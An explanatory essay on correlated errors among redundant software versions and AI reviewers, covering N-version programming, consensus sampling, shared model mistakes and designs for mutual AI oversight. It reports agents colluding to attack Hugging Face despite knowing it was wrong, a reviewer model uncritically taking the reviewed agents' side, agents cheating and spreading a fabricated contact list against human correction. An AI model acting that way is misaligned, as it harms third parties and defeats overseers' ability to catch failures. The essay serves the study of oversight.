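*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students knew they had to work independently and not discuss the project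 with each other.

Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that a shared set would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right results on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have predicted 126 such inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

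Individual pairs could do much worse. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them too. Using version 20 to check version 8 would have caught none of version 8's failures. The correlation between their failures was only about 0.59, because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 handled correctly. So when two checkers have different miss rates, the worse one may add nothing even if the correlation is well below 1.

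About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0° or 180° if the points are in line. More than one of the student programmers forgot the 180° case. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

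Redundancy still helped a great deal. The average program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on about 40 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about one per million.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested the method properly. They objected that the students who wrote the programs had used a "casual programming process", that 200 tests were too few, and that a six-page specification for a small program left little room for diversity. They added that their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, had produced very few identical faults.

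In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. The students had tested their programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests only checked that the programs were fit to include in the experiment. Knight and Leveson also argued that their short specification encouraged diversity because it left the design to the programmers, whereas the 64-page specification in Los Angeles dictated many of the algorithms.

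Knight and Leveson's most important reply was that the Los Angeles researchers had counted identical faults, even though different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also said that nothing published about that experiment shows that anyone tested whether the failures were independent.

One of the critics also objected that a group of programs gives a wrong result only if most of them make similar errors. If they make different errors, their outputs disagree, and the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. The objection is partly valid when doing nothing is safe, but it doesn't apply to reviewers that can only approve or reject, because two reviewers that wrongly approve a plan always agree, even if they made completely different mistakes.

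*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. The team, which included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This makes it hard to blame Knight and Leveson's finding on their methods, although both experiments used small programs.

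The argument then shifted to how much diversity helps. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) treat the assumption of independence as untenable. They say there is clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, still called the correlation of faults a "debatable topic" in a later paper, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk).

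Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. Even less demanding uses can require a lot of testing. If two AI reviewers each miss 1% of bad plans and their failures are independent, both will miss about one bad plan in 10,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate of joint misses is no higher, a developer would have to show the pair about 30,000 plans known to be bad without both reviewers missing any of them.

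### Noticing a risk and minding it

A different reward weighting changes which known risks an agent will tolerate, but does not by itself help the agent notice more risks. If the agent sees no possible loss in a plan, tripling the weight it gives to losses will not change how it evaluates that plan.

Suppose two agents each fail to notice the harm in 20% of bad plans. A cautious agent refuses every plan whose harm it notices, while a bold agent refuses half of those plans. The next table shows the share of bad plans that get past both agents.

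| Pair | They overlook harms independently | They overlook the same harms |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious with cautious | 4% | 20% |
| Cautious with bold | 12% | 20% |

Replacing one cautious agent with a bold one makes no difference if both agents overlook the same harms. If they overlook harms independently, the replacement triples the number of bad plans that go ahead, because the bold agent notices some harms that its partner missed and then accepts them. To catch mistakes, the designer would do better to make both agents cautious and vary what they can notice.

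Preferences can help indirectly if they affect where an agent looks. Suppose half of a retailer's bad plans threaten customers' privacy and half threaten its finances. One agent cares mostly about privacy and the other mostly about money, so each searches hardest for that kind of harm. Each misses 10% of the harms it cares about and 50% of the others, or 30% overall. If they search independently, both miss only 5% of bad plans, compared with the 9% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

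But the agents also have to act on what they find. If the privacy agent notices a financial risk and tolerates it, the retailer depends on the financial agent to notice it too. When each agent objects only to its own kind of harm, 10% of bad plans get through. If the agents tell each other about every risk they find, including those they would accept themselves, the figure falls back to 5%.

A reviewer can also stop risks it has not noticed by refusing every plan it cannot show to be safe. This rule changes the standard of proof rather than the weight given to losses. It will also stop many good plans, and it fails if the reviewer's reasons for thinking a plan safe are mistaken.

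### When only some of the models are safe

A designer may also fear that one of several models is actively unsafe but not know which one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine the models that limits what the unsafe ones can do. It relies on calculating how likely each model was to produce a given answer, which is possible because a language model gives every possible output a probability.

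The designer chooses *s*, the number of models (out of *k*) that they expect to be safe, and *R*, the number of attempts to allow. The procedure is as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it produce an answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have produced exactly that answer.
3. Divide the average of the *s* lowest probabilities by the average of all *k*, and release the answer with a probability equal to the result.
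4. If the answer is not released, start again. After *R* unsuccessful attempts, abstain, which means giving no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. The unsafe one has a 30% chance of producing a particular harmful answer, and the safe ones have a 0.1% chance each. Picking a model at random would produce this answer about 10% of the time. Under the procedure, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of releasing it, because that is the average of the two lowest probabilities. The unsafe model cannot raise this figure by making the answer more likely.

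Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. This limit holds even if nobody knows which models are safest or can recognise an unsafe answer. This matters because some dangers, such as a deliberately hidden flaw in a long program, may be impossible to find by inspecting the output.

The guarantee is possible only because the procedure can abstain. If only one model would give an answer, the procedure can't tell whether that model is unusually clever or unsafe, so it will probably reject the answer. How often it abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible answers, of the lower of the two probabilities they assign to each answer. It is 1 if the models behave identically and 0 if they never give the same answer.

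The next table assumes that two of three models are safe, that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving an unsafe answer, and that their overlap is 0.2.

| Attempts allowed (*R*) | Highest possible chance of an unsafe answer | Highest possible chance of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The limit on abstention requires a majority of the models to be safe. A designer who trusts only one of the three can set *s* to 1 and still keep the limit on risk. But an unsafe model can then force the system to abstain every time, just as a faulty reviewer with a veto can, which is dangerous where inaction can cause harm.

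In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources always hid a number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would release such a picture a third of the time, but the procedure never released one. It abstained on 37% of prompts when allowed one attempt and on none when allowed four. Kalai and colleagues describe the test as a sanity check, since the pictures with hidden numbers were deliberately easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe pictures could be as high as 12%.

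Long answers are much harder to handle. Two perfectly safe models will rarely write the same page of text, so their overlap can be close to zero and the system would almost always abstain. Small risks also add up, so a 0.1% chance that each answer is unsafe becomes a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer in 1,000. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to extend the method to agents that act over many steps.

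Overlap is less of an obstacle when models only have to approve or reject a plan, because there are two possible answers. But the guarantee compares the procedure with the safest models on the same prompt, so it offers less protection on prompts where those models are likely to fail. If two normally reliable reviewers each have a 40% chance of approving a particular dangerous plan, the guarantee limits the procedure's chance of approving it to 80% with two attempts. With three attempts, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

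## How alike are models trained on similar data or by the same developer?

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

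| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

(Chance agreement is lower on the first leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.)

These comparisons probably overstate how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The official answer may also be wrong, in which case two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. If 2% of a test's official answers are wrong, they could account for 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, and 20% for a model that scores 90%.

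This may help explain another of the paper's findings, that more accurate models agree more on their errors. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7, and a shared architecture (the network's basic design) 8.

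A company's name can also be a poor guide to where its model came from. On about 22% of the Helm questions, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar link between accuracy and likeness using a different measure:

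*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is how often two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would pick the same option. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and identical models score 1 if they are certain of their answers.

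For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and give the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, *κ* is (0.76 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.31.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar errors on both tests, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Both studies predate the strongest models of 2026, so the trend may have changed since.

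### When the judge shares the mistake

Similar errors matter for oversight because a reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on their own knowledge. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which was used to measure each model's accuracy and how similar its errors were to each judge's.

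Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since the judges were also more similar to accurate models. After adjustment for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model judged that a small Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the small Qwen model scored lower on the multiple-choice version, at 41% compared with 51%.

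Kim and colleagues saw a related effect when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong.

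Goel and colleagues describe their result as a bias in favour of similar models, like some recruiters' preference for candidates who resemble them. A judge can also produce this pattern without favouritism if it makes the same factual errors as the model it is judging. In that case, hiding which model wrote an answer would make no difference.

### Three numbers that mean different things

The number is higher for forecasting, though harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each forecast's error was the stated probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The pairwise correlations between the models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. They were about the same after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models may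 have seen in training.

Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise", but part of the correlation between their errors comes from subtracting the same outcome from every forecast. Suppose half of all events happen, and two forecasters each give a probability of either 80% or 20%. Each leans the right way four times out of five, and neither is more likely to lean the wrong way when the other does. Both forecasts are still too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 0.64.

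These imaginary forecasters are about as accurate as Claude Sonnet was in the study, so 0.64 is a more useful comparison than zero, though the exact figure would depend on how many of the events happened. The real models still seem alike. All three overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. But a correlation of 0.77 does not mean that one model would repeat 77% of another's mistakes.

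None of these three measures is the correlation in the formula for two checkers both missing a bad decision. The next table uses two invented pairs of models to show how the measures can give conflicting results. The models answer four-option questions and are always certain of their answers.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions each model gets wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Share that both get wrong | 4% | 12% |
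| Same wrong answer when both are wrong, as Kim and colleagues measure it | 100% | 33% |
| *κ*, as Goel and colleagues measure it | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Correlation needed for the joint-failure formula | 0 | 0.5 |

The second pair fails together three times as often as the first, even though the first pair is far more alike by the measure Kim and colleagues use. Two reviewers that can only approve or reject a plan always agree when both are wrong, so the figures of 42% and 60% are of little use for estimating how often two reviewers would approve the same bad plan.

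Exam scores also count all errors equally, but a reviewer's wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals have very different consequences. The correlation between two reviewers' errors depends on which cases they face, so a figure from history and physics questions may not hold for bank transfers. To use the formula, a designer would have to give both reviewers a realistic set of actions known to be bad and count how many each approves and how many both approve.

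Kim and colleagues' hiring experiment comes closer, because it involves decisions to accept or refuse. Twenty models rated 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. The researchers then simulated firms that all advertised the same job, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If each firm had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%.

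Still, some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and 20 good recruiters would have turned them down too. Reviewers who agree more often than chance would predict may share a mistake, or they may all be right.

### How models come to resemble each other

Models trained on overlapping data can learn the same false beliefs. Major developers all train on large parts of the public internet, and Spiro found a hint that this passes human biases on to models. Before ChatGPT was released, people on the forecasting site Metaculus overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models did. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. The correlation across five subjects was 0.87 for these earlier questions but −0.28 for later ones, and five subjects are too few to be confident about either figure.

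Two models can also start from the same trained network. A designer might train one copy to review finances and another to review privacy. Both would then share any of the original network's errors that the extra training didn't correct. On Helm, a Llama model that can interpret images and an earlier text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues think the image model was based on the text-only one. Their figure for shared architecture is weaker evidence about starting networks, because two companies can use the same design and each train it from scratch.

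After initial training, developers fine-tune their models for similar qualities, such as helpfulness and following instructions. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the tendency of more accurate models to make similar errors was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also looked at Mamba, which has a different architecture from most language models, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

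A developer can train one model on another's answers, and the trained model may pick up the other's mistakes as well as its knowledge. This is one reason Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers when they studied the trend. That restriction does not rule out copied mistakes, since a company can train on a competitor's outputs without saying so.

These explanations are hard to separate because most models resemble each other in several of these ways at once. Spiro lists shared data, similar fine-tuning and similar architecture as possible causes but does not test them. Training models from scratch and varying one of these factors at a time would be more informative, but very expensive.

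Agents can also be alike because they share instructions or tools. Two agents that run on different models will both approve a payment to a fraudulent supplier if they rely on the same false record. Exam questions don't measure this kind of likeness because the models answer them without looking anything up. It is the easiest kind for a designer to reduce or increase, because changing it doesn't require training a model.

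*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Such a failure looks like a success from outside, because several agents have checked the work and all approve of it.

### Seeing the harm and joining in

Two agents can make different mistakes and still share a tendency to act in a certain way. The AI manager in Project Vend, for example, seems to have shared its subordinate's eagerness to please customers. Testing their knowledge would not have revealed this, and giving either one more facts would not necessarily have fixed it.

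A much larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. OpenAI let METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

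After reading the same research paper, the agents shared the mistaken belief that the test included a check that OpenAI had never put in place. But this error does not explain why they were willing to attack another company. METR reports that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

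At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but the attack continued. The agents had conventions for holding each other back, including one they called VETO, but they used them to manage shared resources and avoid getting in each other's way, which helped the attack instead of restraining it. The attack died down after a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something external ended them. Hugging Face then locked out the rest.

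The agents joined more readily than the figure of 700 out of 1,200 suggests, because some had little or no time on the message board during the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's approximate figures suggest that Sol agents on the message board were less likely to join the attack. They accounted for about a tenth of the transcripts that METR collected from agents using the board, but only about a twentieth of the attackers. Sol agents could have been less disposed to join, but they may also have started at different times or had less time to do so.

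The case is not a direct test of mutual oversight, because nobody had assigned these agents to check each other. Many also had tasks they could not complete honestly, which gave them a common reason to cheat. The agents were also talking to each other, so their 700 decisions to join were not independent. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which may have made them more willing to follow requests from other agents.

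The investigation also shows how a shared disposition might affect a reviewer. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and found that it often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view uncritically. In one case, Sol failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators asked a second Sol agent to check this assessment, it said the first may have been too harsh. METR found no sign that Sol was deliberately protecting the other agents, but said it could not rule this out.

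### Choosing a different model

Using a reviewer from another developer is the most obvious remedy, and Kim and colleagues' figures suggest it has a modest benefit on average. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more than models from different companies. Cahyono found that pairing different models did not prevent collusion in the verification game.

Mixing developers also failed to stop an error from spreading in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how four agents were organising an event in 2025 when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list. Claude created an empty file with a suitable name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching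 for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

Choosing a reviewer by testing which cases it misses would be better than choosing by who made it. Suppose the main agent fails to notice 10% of bad plans. One reviewer also misses 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the main agent's. Another misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.2. With the first reviewer, 6.4% of bad plans get past both agents. With the second, only 4.4% do, even though it is less accurate, because its misses overlap less with the main agent's.

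Similarly, when Goel and colleagues used small models to train larger ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where their errors had been less like the small model's. The small models also correctly answered some questions that the larger ones got wrong even after training on the correct answers. Larger models trained on the small model's answers instead got 42% of these questions right.

Using a second developer has drawbacks. The designer may have to accept a weaker reviewer, which could reject more good plans, and may have to send confidential information to another company. The designer also has to repeat the tests whenever either company updates its model, because an update could make the two models' errors more alike.

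### Separate judgements and separate evidence

Blind first judgements, in which each agent records its verdict before seeing the other's, are much cheaper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends them because language models tend to drift towards the majority view, and it cites experiments that found this in a range of leading models. The main drawback is that an agent can't use a helpful point from its partner until it has recorded a first answer. The system could let the agents discuss the case afterwards and keep their verdicts from before and after the discussion.

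But blind judgement can't remove the similarity that Kim, Goel, Spiro and their colleagues measured, because the models in their studies had already answered separately. It would not have helped much in the AI Village either, where the agents were misled by a file rather than by each other's votes.

Giving the reviewer different information addresses that problem more directly. An agent responsible for checking where the file came from could have discovered that Claude had just created it. The best evidence for this remedy is Arslan's supply-chain experiment, in which an auditor did far better with the raw documents than with misleading reports. But that experiment shows the value of original evidence and does not show that giving two reviewers different evidence helps.

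Separate evidence takes more work to collect, and more agents may need access to private records. Separate evidence also does little to counter a disposition that the agents share. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face already knew they were doing something wrong.

### Ordinary software and human reviewers

A simple program could have reported that the contact list contained no names. Such a program isn't prone to sycophancy, and its result doesn't change when another agent repeats a false claim. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends combining rule-based checks like this with human review and with AI judges that have different training. The verification game supports using software to check simple rules, such as the one that required a complete log.

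A program can block a payment above £10,000, but it can't easily tell whether a smaller payment is a bribe. If a language model writes the program, the program may lack checks for the same dangers the model would have missed as a reviewer. A designer who wants an independent check should therefore have a person write the rules or test them against past failures.

People can also judge cases that no rule covers, and there is some evidence that they make fewer mistakes than models. In Spiro's study, the combined human forecasts on Metaculus had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the three models. But those forecasts came from at least 20 people per question, many of them experienced, who could follow the news and revise their estimates, while the models gave a single answer based on the question and some background. One tired employee with many approvals to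 review would probably do much worse than the Metaculus crowd.

Human review is also slow. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Even if each had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. METR had three investigators and six days, so it relied on AI agents, which used about $400,000 worth of computing. The investigators then found that the agents made errors a careful person would have avoided, and that checking the agents' work was difficult too.

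*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests limiting how many cases each person reviews and secretly adding known mistakes to test whether reviewers catch them. It also says that reviewers need the authority to stop an agent. People correctly told the AI Village agents that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching until someone intervened to stop them.

Many systems save human time by asking a person to decide only when the AI reviewers disagree, so the person doesn't see the mistakes that the reviewers share. Suppose two reviewers consider 900 good plans and 100 bad ones. Each approves 90% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Both approve about 770 good plans and 12 bad ones, and the person sees none of those 12.

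*Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in new or ambiguous situations. But more than 98% of the unanimous approvals in this example are correct, so stopping all of them would halt the work. If a person instead checked 50 of them at random, the sample would have a slightly better than even chance of including at least one of the 12 bad plans. This would not stop most of the bad plans, but it could reveal a blind spot that the two reviewers would never report themselves.
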